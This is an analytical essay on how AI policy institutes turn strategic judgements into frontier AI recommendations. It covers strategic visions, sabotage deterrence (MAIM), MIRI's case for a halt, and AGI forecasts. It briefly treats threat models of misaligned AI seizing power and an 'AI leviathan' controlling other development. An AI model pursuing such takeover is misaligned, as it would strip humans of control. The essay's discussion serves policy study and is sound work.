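# From strategic analysis to policy recommendations on frontier AI: how policy institutes do it and where it fails

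## What it means to base AI policy advice on strategy

Frontier AI refers to the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Newer models quickly overtake them. A few companies, most of them in the United States and China, build these systems. Governments have to decide what to require of the companies, which computer chips to let other countries buy, and how to prepare for accidents and misuse. Policy institutes, or think tanks, supply much of the analysis behind those decisions. They study a public problem, decide what should be done and try to persuade officials to do it.

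An institute can reason from values by taking a principle such as fairness or transparency and asking what rule would honour it. Institutes that specialise in frontier AI more often reason from judgements about how AI, its developers or states will behave. Such a judgement is a *strategic consideration* when it changes which policy is best. For example, if AI companies cannot stop a determined foreign intelligence service from stealing their models, a government gains little by forbidding the export of those models until the companies' security improves. An adviser who believes this will put security first. The claim that AI will matter a great deal to the economy is also true, but it is not a strategic consideration because it is compatible with almost any policy.

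### From a crux to a recommendation

Advisers disagree about most strategic considerations because the evidence is limited. A *crux* is an uncertain question whose answer would change someone's preferred strategy. One can test whether a question is a crux for an adviser by asking what she would recommend if the answer were the opposite of what she expects. If her recommendation would stay the same, her disagreement with her opponents has another cause.

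*Advanced AI Governance*, Matthijs Maas's literature review for the Institute for Law and AI (LawAI), ties cruxes to "strategic parameters", features of the world that largely determine what kind of problem advanced AI poses. Some are technical, such as how soon very powerful systems will arrive and how hard it will be to make them do what their designers intend (the alignment problem). Others concern who will build the systems first and how those developers will use them, or when and how a government could usefully intervene. People who disagree about these parameters will tend to favour different policies even if they want the same future.

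*Strategic Visions in AI Governance*, by Delaney, Kostylew and colleagues, describes most of the reasoning that leads from such views to advice. In its account, views on cruxes help an adviser choose a *strategic vision*, a high-level view of how the world could get safely through the arrival of very powerful AI. The vision then shapes her *policy objectives*, the changes in the world that a policy aims at, such as better security at AI companies. Officials cannot act on an objective until someone turns it into a *recommendation*, a specific action for a named body that could take it. For example, the objective of better security could become a recommendation that Congress fund a named agency to test the companies' defences against theft.

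Changing an early assumption can change every recommendation that depends on it. *Analysis of Global AI Governance Strategies* compares three broad strategies: developing AI cooperatively, seeking a strategic advantage over rivals, and halting development worldwide. It rates cooperation best if powerful AI is still some way off and alignment is fairly easy. If time is shorter or alignment moderately hard, and rivals seem unlikely to cooperate, the case for seeking an advantage grows, though that strategy carries the most risk of its own. A moratorium may be necessary if alignment is very hard or time is extremely short, but it is the least feasible of the three. An adviser who revises her estimate of how hard alignment is may therefore have to drop her whole programme, including policies that aren't about alignment.

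Beliefs of this sort also affect whom to advise, as Allan Dafoe, the political scientist who led the Centre for the Governance of AI at Oxford, argued in his essay *AI Governance* (2020). Someone who expects a single machine agent to surpass humanity soon should concentrate on the few groups likely to build it. Someone who sees AI as a general-purpose technology, like steam power or electricity, has to worry about nuclear command systems, labour markets and competition law, and so needs to advise many more officials. Dafoe took both views seriously and wanted the field to prepare for both.

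### What a principle leaves open

In the late 2010s, many organisations that wanted to guide AI published principles. *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (Mittelstadt, 2019) reports at least 84 such initiatives. Their principles seemed to have converged on something close to the four classic principles of medical ethics: respect for autonomy, doing good, avoiding harm, and justice.

Hardly anyone rejects the principle that AI should be safe and transparent, but it does not determine whether the United States should try to widen its technological lead over China. Two advisers can sincerely hold the principle and give opposite recommendations.

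One analyst believes that the rivalry will continue whatever the United States does, that neither side could check whether the other was keeping an agreement, and that a country well ahead can give up some of its lead to do safety testing. She wants a wider American lead and may recommend that the Commerce Department license fewer chip exports. Her colleague expects China to respond to a widening lead with a crash programme or sabotage, after which both sides would skip safety tests. He wants rough parity and some means of verifying restraint, so he may recommend that the State Department open talks on inspections. Delaney and colleagues observe more generally that a larger American lead looks less valuable in strategic visions meant to preserve an international balance of power.

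The two advisers disagree about facts, or at least about forecasts, and researchers can work on those. Dafoe (2018), in *AI Governance*, a research agenda that shares its main title with the later essay, asked how much it matters to the world whether the leading developer has a large margin. He also conjectured when states would be likelier to cooperate on powerful AI:

- both sides see a strong interest in an agreement;
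- they otherwise trust each other;
- they agree on what compliance would look like;
- each can verify the other's compliance easily and fast;
- a side that kept its word would lose little if the other cheated;
- neither has much else to gain by cheating.

Dafoe thought AI did worse than other domains on the last four and might do better on the first two, partly because China and the West then had a relatively cooperative relationship by the standards of arms races. Four years later, Washington imposed broad controls on chip exports to China. Unlike a principle such as "AI should be transparent", a strategic judgement can go out of date, and any recommendation that depends on it then goes out of date too.

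*The Role and Limits of Principles in AI Ethics* (Whittlestone, Nyrup and colleagues, 2019) draws on decades of argument in medical ethics to give three reasons why principles are so little help here. First, most are too general. People with very different politics can all endorse AI "for the benefit of humanity" because the phrase commits them to almost nothing. Second, principles conflict with each other. A committee of the British House of Lords held it unacceptable to deploy an AI system with a substantial effect on someone's life unless the system could give a full and satisfactory explanation of its decisions. Yet some diagnostic algorithms were already more accurate than doctors and could not necessarily explain themselves to that standard, so the rule might lead to avoidable deaths. Third, people interpret the key terms differently, so those who all favour fairness can still disagree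 deeply about what it is.

Whittlestone and colleagues wanted the field to study these conflicts case by case. They argued that some are permanent but many exist only because of the current state of technology or society, and that telling them apart requires finding out what is technically possible and how people use AI. The ethicist therefore has to answer factual questions much like those the strategist starts with.

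Strategic advice still needs principles. The two advisers needed some prior commitment, for instance that a great-power war would be a catastrophe, to turn their views about China into a recommendation. A strategist who wanted her country to dominate whatever the consequences could accept every forecast her colleague makes and still advise the opposite. Principles supply the values that make one outcome better than another, and they also limit the means. A government could widen its lead by abolishing safety tests, and the principle of safety is a reason to refuse even if abolishing them makes strategic sense. Narrow principles set such limits best. Whittlestone and colleagues cite industry pledges not to develop technology for autonomous weapons, which are specific enough to hold a company to, though they cover one sector and have many dissenters. Broader principles can still be a starting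 point for technical standards and regulation.

One weakness of strategic judgements is that people come to treat them as settled, and the obvious example is the idea that AI development is a race between great powers. *Pragmatic pluralism* (Turobov, Coyle and Harding, 2025) comes from a Cambridge project that rejects this "arms race" story and looks for policies of collaboration. The project's researchers went through 1,041 policy documents produced over a decade by nine international bodies, including NATO and the African Union. If the race story were right, those documents should have split along geopolitical lines, but the Bennett School of Public Policy (2026), which hosts the project, reported that forums with very different members had arrived at functionally equivalent priorities. This is decent evidence of what governments will agree to in joint texts, but much weaker evidence of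 what Washington or Beijing would do with a system that gave one of them a military edge. Neither would need a forum's consent, and joint texts tend to leave out whatever the members could not agree on.

### How researchers came to give advice

In 2018 few people could have reasoned all the way from strategic analysis to a policy recommendation. Dafoe's research agenda, published that August, divided research on AI governance into three clusters and compared them to parts of planning a new city. Research on the technical landscape is like studying the price and strength of steel, research on AI politics is like studying the developers, residents and businesses who want different things from the city, and research on ideal governance is like drawing up the master plan. The agenda contained pages of questions, and Dafoe warned readers not to expect strong advice about which to take up first.

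Three days after the date on that document, *Governing AI* (Creighton, 2018) reported a franker admission from Jade Leung, a researcher in the same Oxford group. Leung said the group did not yet have "sufficiently robust and concrete policy recommendations" for the near term, because the problem was too uncertain. Much of its work was still framing the issues.

In the slides for his 2019 talk *AI Strategy, Policy, and Governance*, Dafoe added policy as a fourth cluster to the other three and defined it as the "translation of long-term goals into concrete near-term policy actions". His example was the windfall clause, a promise by AI companies to share profits above some enormous threshold, say a trillion dollars a year, among all of humanity. The goal, that everyone should benefit from superintelligent AI, is a matter of principle, but the case for acting early is strategic. A company gives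 up almost nothing by promising money it will probably never earn, but would find the same promise very expensive once it expected those profits.

Dafoe valued the work more for the experts it trained than for such proposals. In the 2020 essay he predicted that any attempt to write a plan for the international control of AI many years in advance was "almost guaranteed to fail", and he cited nuclear weapons as a precedent. H. G. Wells imagined atomic bombs in 1913 and helped the physicist Leo Szilard to see the danger early, but the outcome of the actual attempt at international control in 1945 and 1946 depended on espionage, bargaining over Eastern Europe and the temperaments of a few men. Dafoe thought that competent experts whom decision makers already trust are what helps at such a moment. He guessed that perhaps 80 per cent of the value of AI governance research lay in developing these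 experts, and only the rest in the written product. This is one man's estimate, and the group he ran existed partly to train such experts. The nuclear case is still evidence against expecting to derive a finished policy from a theory of how AI will develop.

Uncertainty about objectives lasted well into the 2020s. In late 2022 the *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance* asked 229 people whom its organisers thought knowledgeable about the subject how they would feel about funding for each of 53 possible goals, and 107 responded. The organisers ran the survey because they saw a lack of strategic clarity as a key bottleneck for the field.

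Maas's literature review organised the field more practically, into three kinds of research. Problem-clarifying research aims to establish the strategic parameters, which informs views on cruxes. Option-identifying research identifies which actors could shape advanced AI and what levers they hold. For example, a legislature can create a licensing regime, a government can control exports, and a company's board can pause a project. Prescriptive research sets priorities and drafts proposals, based on some view of the problem and the options. Maas found more organised work on the character of the problem than on concrete proposals. He estimated that his review covered at most about 70 per cent of existing work, because so much was unpublished.

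Maas's *Strategic Perspectives on Long-term AI Governance* distinguishes strategic clarity, consensus and coherence, which helps answer how far advisers need to agree before any of them acts. Strategic clarity means having a well-grounded account of how particular actions would lead to a good outcome. Consensus means that nearly everyone shares one such account. Coherence requires only that different groups' efforts do not undermine each other. Maas thought the field needed at least one clear account before it could act for the long term, but left open whether it needed consensus. Policy institutes work without consensus, publishing rival advice based on their own views of the key disputed questions.

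### The institutes and their audiences

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, where Delaney and Kostylew did their work, is among the most specialised policy institutes. Its website describes it as a nonpartisan think tank working at the intersection of AI, national security and geopolitics. Its researchers write for Congress, the executive branch, industry, academia and civil society, on subjects including chip export controls and preparedness for AI-powered threats. The Centre for the Governance of AI began at Oxford, has since grown beyond it, and is now led by Ben Garfinkel. Dafoe left for Google DeepMind, and told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, that an adviser inside a company understands its decisions better and can reach more of the people who make them.

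Two larger American institutions study AI among other subjects. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), at Georgetown University, studies the security effects of new technologies for policymakers, and its analysts have developed a method for finding the assumptions behind a policy proposal. RAND, a nonprofit that grew out of military research in the 1940s, does much of its work for US federal agencies.

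The Institute for Law and AI (LawAI) studies legal questions that can defeat a recommendation even when the strategy behind it is sound. Its analysis *What Might the End of Chevron Deference Mean for AI Governance?* concerns the doctrine under which American courts deferred to federal agencies' reasonable readings of unclear statutes. The Supreme Court ended the doctrine in 2024, so an adviser who wants an agency to extend an old law to AI can now expect less deference from judges. In Europe, the Centre for Future Generations (CFG) advises policymakers on emerging technology. Its staff used five scenarios for AI development to arrive at the twenty policy options for Europe in *AI Preparedness*.

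Some institutes are open about their commitments. The Future of Life Institute, which published Creighton's article, campaigns to steer powerful technologies away from extreme risks. The Institute for Public Policy Research (IPPR), on the British centre-left, wants European governments to direct AI towards public value, and its *Acceleration is not a strategy* argues that policy has so far been too timid. On the American right, the Heritage Foundation writes for conservative lawmakers, while the libertarian Cato Institute argues for limited government and is wary of new regulation. These institutes differ partly in their values and partly over whether a government agency would use new powers over AI companies well, a question that has little to do with the technology.

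## Choosing a goal and a route to it

An analyst advising a government on frontier AI has to choose where to start. She can describe the world she hopes for once very powerful AI exists and work back to the policies that lead there. She can take a particular harm, such as an engineered epidemic, and look for points where a government could interrupt it. Or she can pick a decision that an official or a company will probably face soon and work out the right choice. Most institutes mix the three, but the starting point affects which policies an analyst considers.

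### Starting from an end state

In a 2024 essay for the research group Convergence Analysis, Katzke and Bullock argued that people working on AI governance should state their *theory of victory*, meaning a lasting safe end state and a plausible strategy for reaching it. BlueDot Impact's *Visions of Victory*, a unit in an online course on AI policy, includes the essay.

They want an end state in which the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI, one that ends humanity or permanently ruins its prospects, is negligible and stays so for hundreds or thousands of years. The period matters because small risks add up, and a risk of 1 per cent a year leaves only about a 37 per cent chance of getting through a century. The end state should also preserve *optionality*, the range of choices that remain open later, so that nobody locks in a mediocre future because it is safe. The strategy for reaching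 it has to be plausible, which rules out persuading every AI company to stop voluntarily tomorrow. It also has to include actions that someone can take, so hoping for an unforeseen technical barrier doesn't qualify.

Katzke and Bullock discussed three candidates and did not choose between them:

- **A moratorium.** Countries agree not to develop AI beyond some threshold. They can lift the ban later if safeguards improve, but every party has a strong incentive to cheat. Better algorithms also let small computers do what once needed a data centre, so a permanent ban might eventually have to cover personal computers.
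- **An "AI leviathan".** A single well-controlled AI system, or an agency equipped with one, stops anyone else from building a dangerous system. This solves the problem of enforcement. If the designers make a mistake, though, people may never be able to correct it.
- **Defensive acceleration.** Governments pay for defensive uses of AI, for instance in computer security and protection against epidemics, so that defence stays ahead of attack. This forbids the least, but companies follow profit, and engineers often can't tell in advance which side a technology will favour.

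One argument for describing the whole end state first is that a policy against one harm can make another worse. If a government moves all frontier development into one guarded facility, for example, it makes theft harder but makes it easier for the people in charge to seize power. An analyst who has to describe the whole end state will notice the second effect, which an analyst working only on theft may miss.

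The history of nuclear weapons is less encouraging. In 1945 the philosopher Bertrand Russell proposed that the United States use its brief monopoly to impose disarmament on other countries, if necessary by war. The physicist Niels Bohr tried to win Roosevelt and Churchill over to cooperation with the Soviet Union. Both had something like a theory of victory, but the world followed neither and settled into mutual deterrence, although Albert Einstein had argued that a world of several nuclear-armed states was intolerable. Deterrence also fails Katzke and Bullock's test, because it works only as long as the leaders of nuclear powers behave more or less rationally.

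### Starting from a harm

A *threat model* is a step-by-step account of how a specific harm could come about. Suppose an analyst worries that someone without much training will use AI to cause an epidemic. In her threat model, a company trains a system that can guide laboratory work, and a malicious user gets access to it or a thief copies it. The user then orders genetic material from a commercial supplier, and grows and releases a pathogen before anyone notices. The analyst can then ask who could stop the harm at each step. The company could test the system before release, the supplier could screen its orders, and a public health agency could look for new pathogens in wastewater.

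Of the three starting points, this one leads most quickly to a job for a named body. It suits the way governments divide responsibility, since a health ministry can act on the epidemic without having a view on superintelligence. Researchers can also test the steps separately, for example by measuring how much an AI system helps a novice in a laboratory.

The weakness is in choosing the threat models. *Scenario planning for AI x-risk* (2024) treats threat models and theories of victory as two standards for judging a strategy, and warns that threat models of existential catastrophe are hard to specify and use. No such catastrophe has happened, so an analyst can't check her list of threat models against past cases as an aviation regulator can. Even a strategy that breaks every chain of events on the list doesn't address the ones she missed.

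### Starting from a decision close at hand

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, wanted to fund work that would make the arrival of transformative AI go better, but many actions that would help under one theory of how things will unfold would do harm under another. In *AI strategy nearcasting* (2022), he proposed answering the strategic questions on the assumption that the key events happen in a world otherwise much like today's. The name plays on election "nowcasts", which estimate who would win if the vote took place today.

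His own nearcast concerned an imaginary company called Magma, whose leaders have good reason to think that within about a year they can build an AI system able to automate much of science. Magma trains its systems largely by rewarding behaviour that human judges approve of, and it knows little about what goes on inside them. It can hold a system back for safety reasons for six to 24 months without a less careful competitor overtaking it. Karnofsky asked what Magma should do with that time, and what an imaginary international agency should do about Magma.

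This is a much more tractable problem than how humanity should govern AI. Karnofsky added that if transformative AI comes soon, the world will look much as it does now and people will have little time to think, so preparation is most useful in the cases a nearcast describes. Analysts can also repeat the exercise every few years and see whether their advice changes. He conceded that this is not a good way to learn from experience, only better than most of what the field has. Nobody can compare methods for analyzing transformative AI with many past results, as election forecasters can with theirs.

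Karnofsky also saw a tension in his scenario, because a world that has hardly changed a year before transformative AI must then change very abruptly. He expected reality to differ on this point. The assumption that Magma has time to delay deserves as much suspicion. An adviser who thinks Magma's competitors are six weeks behind has to drop most of the advice that tells Magma to take its time, or find a government that can make Magma and its competitors wait.

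For an institute with an official to persuade, a nearcast or a threat model is usually the better place to start, because both identify someone who can act. Both still require an end state. Magma's directors, for example, have to know what the delay is for, because they would use it differently if they hoped to share the technology under international supervision than if they hoped to help their own government secure a permanent lead.

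### Nine visions and four ratings

The most systematic comparison of such hopes is the IAPS study by Oscar Delaney, Maria Kostylew, Oliver Guest and Peter Wildeford, which sets out nine strategic visions. An earlier sequence, *Strategic Perspectives on Long-term AI Governance*, covered 15 views. The visions in the IAPS study differ in how far and in what way governments get involved, how centralised AI development is, and how the great powers relate to each other. BlueDot Impact describes the resulting map as having two axes, from private to government control and from centralised to distributed development. A single state-run project like the Manhattan Project would be near the government-controlled, centralised corner, and an open market of competing companies near the opposite one.

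Delaney and colleagues judged each vision by how well it deals with three severe risks:

- misaligned AI systems, which do not share their designers' goals, take power for themselves;
- competition over AI leads to war;
- a small group of people uses AI to concentrate power in its own hands.

They also rated how feasible each vision is. They present the results in a table colored red, yellow and green, where green means low risk or high feasibility.

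Keeping the three risks separate helps because measures against one often worsen another. A single national project can move slowly and test thoroughly because it has no domestic competitor, which should reduce the risk of an AI takeover. But it also gives whoever runs it enormous power and may alarm foreign governments. Spreading development across many companies and countries disperses that power, but safety then depends on the most careless company. An analyst who worries mainly about AI takeover and one who worries mainly about tyranny can therefore agree on every colour in the table and still choose different visions.

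The authors rightly call their ratings subjective. The colours show what four researchers at one institute think, and aren't based on an experiment or an outside panel. They are still useful because a reader who disagrees can point to the exact rating she disputes. She might accept that an international project would be safe, for instance, but think it far less feasible than the authors do.

Delaney and colleagues include the pace of AI progress and how far AI will transform geopolitics among the cruxes that divide the visions. If progress is very fast, diplomats won't have time to negotiate and staff a new international body, so any vision that needs one becomes less feasible. If AI affects the balance of power about as much as earlier industrial technologies did, governments have less reason to fight over it, and visions designed mainly to prevent a war lose much of their appeal. *A tool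 for visualizing the worldviews of AI governance* shows where individual thinkers stand on the framework's cruxes and which vision each seems to favour most. Its author had found that small differences in people's assumptions compound into large differences in what they want done.

The study's most practical part compares how well policy objectives work across the visions. Better cybersecurity at AI developers helps in almost all of them, because model theft can defeat a careful company, a national project or a treaty. The value of a larger American lead over China varies much more, as the two advisers' dispute over chip exports suggested. AI Futures Project's *Early US policy priorities for AGI* describes four plans for the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do. One of the plans requires a US lead of at least a year.

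An objective that suits eight visions out of nine isn't necessarily better than one that suits three. The visions aren't equally likely, several may resemble each other, and the analysts chose which to include. An objective can also seem to suit every vision because it is vague. "Better cybersecurity" could mean that employees use stronger passwords or that a company can keep out the world's best-resourced intelligence services. That difference can matter a great deal in the vision where countries restrain each other by threatening sabotage.

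### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) sets out that vision. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time. They modelled their strategy for superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, on mutual assured destruction, under which neither side launches its nuclear missiles because the other could still retaliate. Under what they named mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), no country rushes to build superintelligence because its rivals would wreck the project before it finished. They thought this already described the position of the leading AI powers, and they wanted governments to make the arrangement more stable.

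In December 2025 Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, broke the argument into three premises, using the United States as the leader and China as the saboteur:

1. China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence.
2. If so, China will attack American AI projects to prevent it, and the attacks will delay them by at least six months.
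3. If so, the United States will back down rather than risk a world war.

The first premise depends on how quickly a small lead could grow. Once AI systems can do AI research without human help, each generation could speed up work on the next, and the leader might pull far enough ahead to dominate everyone else militarily. If the Americans lose control of their system, China would suffer too. However, even a very capable AI might not disable every Chinese nuclear warhead, and a few dozen surviving warheads would be enough to deter an attack. Many influential people in China also doubt that today's language models lead to superintelligence, so they may not see the threat in time. Delaney put the chance that the premise is true at about 70 per cent.

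The second premise is that the Chinese leadership would act on its fear. Its options range from cyberattacks on training runs, covert sabotage of power lines and the assassination of researchers to missile strikes and nuclear detonations high in the atmosphere that would destroy electronics across the continent. The motive is strong, because the United States has sometimes overthrown governments it disliked and could hardly bind itself not to do so again. But an attack would risk retaliation, and China might hope to catch up by stealing American models instead, which would give it less need to attack. Delaney estimated the probability of this premise at about 60 per cent.

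The third premise also got about 60 per cent. American voters care little about dominating the world through AI but would care a great deal about a nuclear war. China would probably accept limits on its own projects in return. But hawks in Washington might refuse to be seen giving way, or the companies might carry on in underground data centres.

Multiplying the three estimates gives 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 25 per cent. Delaney describes the premises as largely independent, but the multiplication doesn't require that, since each later estimate already assumes that the earlier premises hold. The result is sensitive to the estimates, rising to 39 per cent if each is ten percentage points higher and falling to 15 if each is ten points lower. Delaney's second premise is also awkward because it requires attacks that actually cause a delay, while deterrence works best when nobody has to attack.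 If Washington held back because it expected sabotage, Hendrycks and his co-authors would have been right even though the second premise had never come true.

Other critics have focused on the comparison with nuclear weapons. Wildeford and Delaney's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* warned that a race for superintelligence could produce confrontations more dangerous than the Cuban missile crisis, partly because the rules of engagement are much less clear. A nuclear launch is a single unmistakable event, but an AI project becomes dangerous gradually, so a country could add computing power a little at a time without ever giving its rival an obvious occasion to strike. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) identified another assumption, that outsiders can observe dangerous progress and stop it before anyone builds a system smarter than humans.

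Hendrycks and Adam Khoja defended the proposal in AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*. They argued that ordinary military advantages hurt rivals but are bearable, while sole possession of superintelligence would not be. An American promise to use such a system only for peaceful purposes, they argued, would not reassure Russia. They also gave the critics something closer to an observable event, an "intelligence recursion" in which AI does AI research with full autonomy. They thought this was the most likely path to dominance and distinguished it from research in which AI assists people.

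That distinction would be less clear to a foreign intelligence service watching a company hand over its research bit by bit than it is on paper. Delaney's review has better answers to the problem of red lines. One is that ambiguity can also deter. No one knows exactly what a Russian aircraft would have to do before a NATO country shot it down, but Russia is still more cautious than it would be if nobody ever shot. Another is that an attacker can begin with minor sabotage, which shows the other side where the line is while there is still time to negotiate. These answers suggest that threats would have some effect, but they give little reason to think the effect would be stable, because each side would be learning the other's limits by testing them.

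### From deterrence to recommendations

Sabotage deterrence could be likely but undesirable, so an adviser has to compare it with the alternative. Delaney considered three outcomes: threats of sabotage escalate into nuclear war, they produce a long joint slowdown, or China does nothing and the United States races ahead alone. The value of the slowdown is the chance of solving alignment with the extra time, multiplied by the value of a future the two countries share. For the race, it is the chance of solving alignment without the extra time, multiplied by the value of a future the United States dominates.

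To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the chance of solving alignment is 50 per cent in a race and 80 per cent after a slowdown. Suppose also that the American future a race would bring and the shared future a slowdown would bring are equally good, and that nuclear war and failed alignment are both worth nothing. If the threats lead to war with probability *w* and otherwise to a slowdown, deterrence is better when 0.8 × (1 − *w*) is greater than 0.5, or when *w* is below 37.5 per cent. An adviser who accepts the same forecasts but thinks the shared future only 70 per cent as good as the American one should reject deterrence unless *w* is below about 11 per cent.

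The answer changes most of the advice that follows, as Delaney's two sets of recommendations show.

| Subject | If deterrence is better than racing | If racing is better than deterrence |
|---|---|---|
| Data centres | Build them in remote places, and stop short of the highest level of cybersecurity | Harden them, and learn to spread training over many sites |
| Relations with China | Make China more aware of the risks of racing | Give China credible reasons to think the United States won't crush it |
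| Military planning | Prepare options for halting a rival's project | Commit credibly to severe retaliation for sabotage |

The reasoning behind the seemingly perverse entry on cybersecurity is that China is less likely to panic over a false rumour if it can see into American projects, and doesn't need missiles if it can stop those projects with a cyberattack. Cases like this are presumably why Delaney and colleagues don't say that better security is desirable in every vision. But weaker security would be hard to recommend to a company whose models criminals also want to steal, and I know of no way to build a defence that lets in Chinese state hackers and keeps criminals out.

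Delaney found three measures worthwhile on either view: research on how to verify an agreement, research on alignment, and efforts to make the US government take AI risks more seriously. Verification matters most to deterrence because, without it, each side has to fear that the other is building superintelligence in secret, which renews the pressure to move first.

### The case for an international halt

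The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit in California, is the best-known advocate of stopping. It argues that nobody knows how to make a system much smarter than humans do what its designers intend, and that an uncontrolled system of that kind could kill everyone. If so, an American lead would only determine which country causes the disaster, and a race between responsible companies would end as badly as one between reckless ones. Deterrence would help only if it stopped both the country making the threats and its rival.

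A person can find this argument persuasive without being certain of any of it. If a halt proves unnecessary, governments can end it after losing some years of medical and economic progress, whereas extinction is irreversible. Someone who puts the danger at 10 per cent could reasonably accept a long delay to remove most of it, provided the halt would hold.

MIRI researchers have described a two-stage route. Countries first build an "off switch", the shared ability to monitor and restrict dangerous AI activities. They may then use it to halt frontier development and deployment until the field has justified confidence that it can resume without catastrophe. The halt would have to be backed by force. In *TIME* in 2023, MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote that signatories to a moratorium should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". MIRI's piece on deterrence, part of a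 series in which individual authors speak for themselves, starts from that line because both proposals need someone to detect a forbidden project and stop it in time. The important difference is that under a treaty everyone knows in advance what the limit is and who may enforce it.

An adviser who accepts this case would recommend talks with China on limits, a public record of where advanced chips are, inspectors with access to data centres, and legal powers to shut down a training run. She would oppose subsidies for faster frontier development and value an American lead mainly as something to bargain with. Some of her recommendations also appeal to people with other plans. The AI Futures Project names only a few policies it is entirely comfortable with, including a select committee on AGI, a chip registry, and a package for refitting data centres so that their chips can run existing models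 but not train new ones.

*The Stories We Govern By* (2025) criticises this way of reasoning. It treats MIRI's position as one of several narratives about AI, each with its own assumptions about risk, and argues that they can narrow the range of policies a government considers. It prefers pragmatic regulation to what it calls speculative dogmatism. The warning is fair, and it applies as much to people who believe in a race as to MIRI. But MIRI's recommendation depends on whether it is right about alignment, which this criticism doesn't settle. The practical objection to a halt is more serious, because the United States and China would have to agree to it, check on each other and go on doing so for as long as alignment remains unsolved, while the forbidden technology becomes cheaper to build.

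### If AI is a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, start from a very different forecast. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) they compare AI to electricity and the internet. They expect AI to be important, but call it "normal" because they think people will adopt it over decades and can stay in control of it, as they did with other general-purpose technologies.

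Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments have time to observe real harms from AI and respond to them, because new capabilities take time to have effects. Researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, and then hospitals, banks and ministries must reorganise their work around the products, which takes longest. Where mistakes are dangerous, users and regulators wait for evidence that a system is safe. Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that safety can be a property of the model alone. The same request for a persuasive email could come from a marketer or a fraudster, and the model lacks the information to distinguish them, so the better defences are often elsewhere, in email filters and bank procedures.

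Their recommendations centre on resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from harms that nobody predicted. They oppose policies that try to keep powerful AI in a few hands. They argue that such policies are hard to enforce and make everyone dependent on a few companies whose failure would affect everybody. An adviser who agrees would spend money on securing hospital and utility software, on reporting systems for AI accidents, and on technical staff for existing regulators. She would see little value in a plan to bomb data centres, and she would consider a global halt an enormous sacrifice to avoid an unlikely event.

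The slow-adoption argument is weakest for AI companies, which can use a new model in their own research the day they finish it, without waiting for regulators or cautious customers. If that research quickly produces much better models, the rest of society may not have decades to adapt.

A defender of their view could answer that AI improves fastest on tasks with checkable answers. A computer can check a proof or test a program thousands of times an hour, and AI can learn from the results, but nobody can check a health service reform that way. AI might therefore become very good at programming and speed up some AI research, while progress everywhere else is still limited by how fast people and organisations change.

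This reply is harder to dismiss than a claim that AI will soon stop improving, because if it is right, we should expect fast progress in mathematics and programming. It would be less plausible if AI systems became equally good at running organisations or planning research over several years, where success is slow and hard to measure. MIRI's supporters could reply that a system needn't be good at everything to be dangerous, and that breaking into computers is a task where success can be checked.

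In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) propose that democratic governments avoid overregulating AI in the short term while building the capacity to regulate it competently if that becomes necessary. BlueDot Impact tells its students that Narayanan and Kapoor reach a position close to this one from a very different forecast, and asks them where the two pairs disagree. They may agree on hiring experts and collecting information about what AI companies are doing, in which case those recommendations don't depend on how fast AI progresses. A government's decision about whether to use its new powers does depend on it. Winter and Bullock would wait until the need for regulation is clear, but MIRI argues that by the time it is clear to everyone, there may be nobody left who can act on it.

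## Gathering evidence about futures nobody can observe

Whether a government can safely wait before it regulates depends on how fast AI will improve and how companies and other states will react. Nobody can observe either in advance, so advisers rely on indirect evidence from forecasts, scenarios, games in which people play governments and companies, comparisons with older technologies, and expert opinion. These can all inform a recommendation, but a vivid scenario doesn't establish how likely an event is, and officials who have a forecast of when it will happen still need to decide how to respond.

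### Forecasts of when powerful AI will arrive

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), written for RAND, reviews the main forecasting methods. Language models drafted most of the text. The researchers directed and checked it, and acknowledge that the models may share blind spots. Some forecasters survey AI researchers. Websites such as Metaculus pool many people's predictions and score them for accuracy. Modellers estimate how much computing power would match a human brain and project when developers will have it. Others extend a trend, such as the length of the software tasks that AI agents can complete with a 50% success rate, which doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

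Sarma and colleagues trust the direction of these forecasts much more than the dates. They rate six signals:

| Signal | Robustness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in computing power for training | High | Better AI needs it but may need other things too |
| Investment by AI companies | High | Markets can be irrational |
| Shift of forecasts towards earlier dates | High | Definitions vary, and the forecasters may be a biased sample |
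| Steady gains from larger models and more data | Medium | The pattern may break if methods change |
| Specific dates for AGI | Low | Nobody has a track record |
| Effects on the economy | Low | Disciplines disagree about how fast AI will spread |

Robustness here means that a signal is consistent and independent of the others, not that it predicts AGI accurately. Even by that standard, the rating for investment looks generous. As the review points out, the biggest spenders often make the boldest predictions, and a company may spend heavily only because it fears what happens if a rival reaches AGI first.

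The robust signals can justify measures that are useful no matter when AGI arrives, such as hiring officials who can test AI systems, but not a law timed to take effect a year before AGI. RAND's advice on acting under uncertainty is mostly about measures of the first kind.

The wording of a forecasting question can move the median answer by decades. A 2023 survey of AI researchers gave a median of 2047 for "high-level machine intelligence", when machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, but 2116 for the full automation of labour. Both questions told respondents to consider feasibility and ignore adoption, though Sarma and colleagues attribute the later date partly to the time an economy takes to adopt a technology. Jobs consist of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every job, and the two dates ought to be close. The 69-year gap suggests that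 many respondents had no settled view and were influenced by the wording. The answers also shifted over time, as a similar survey only a year earlier gave medians of 2060 and 2164.

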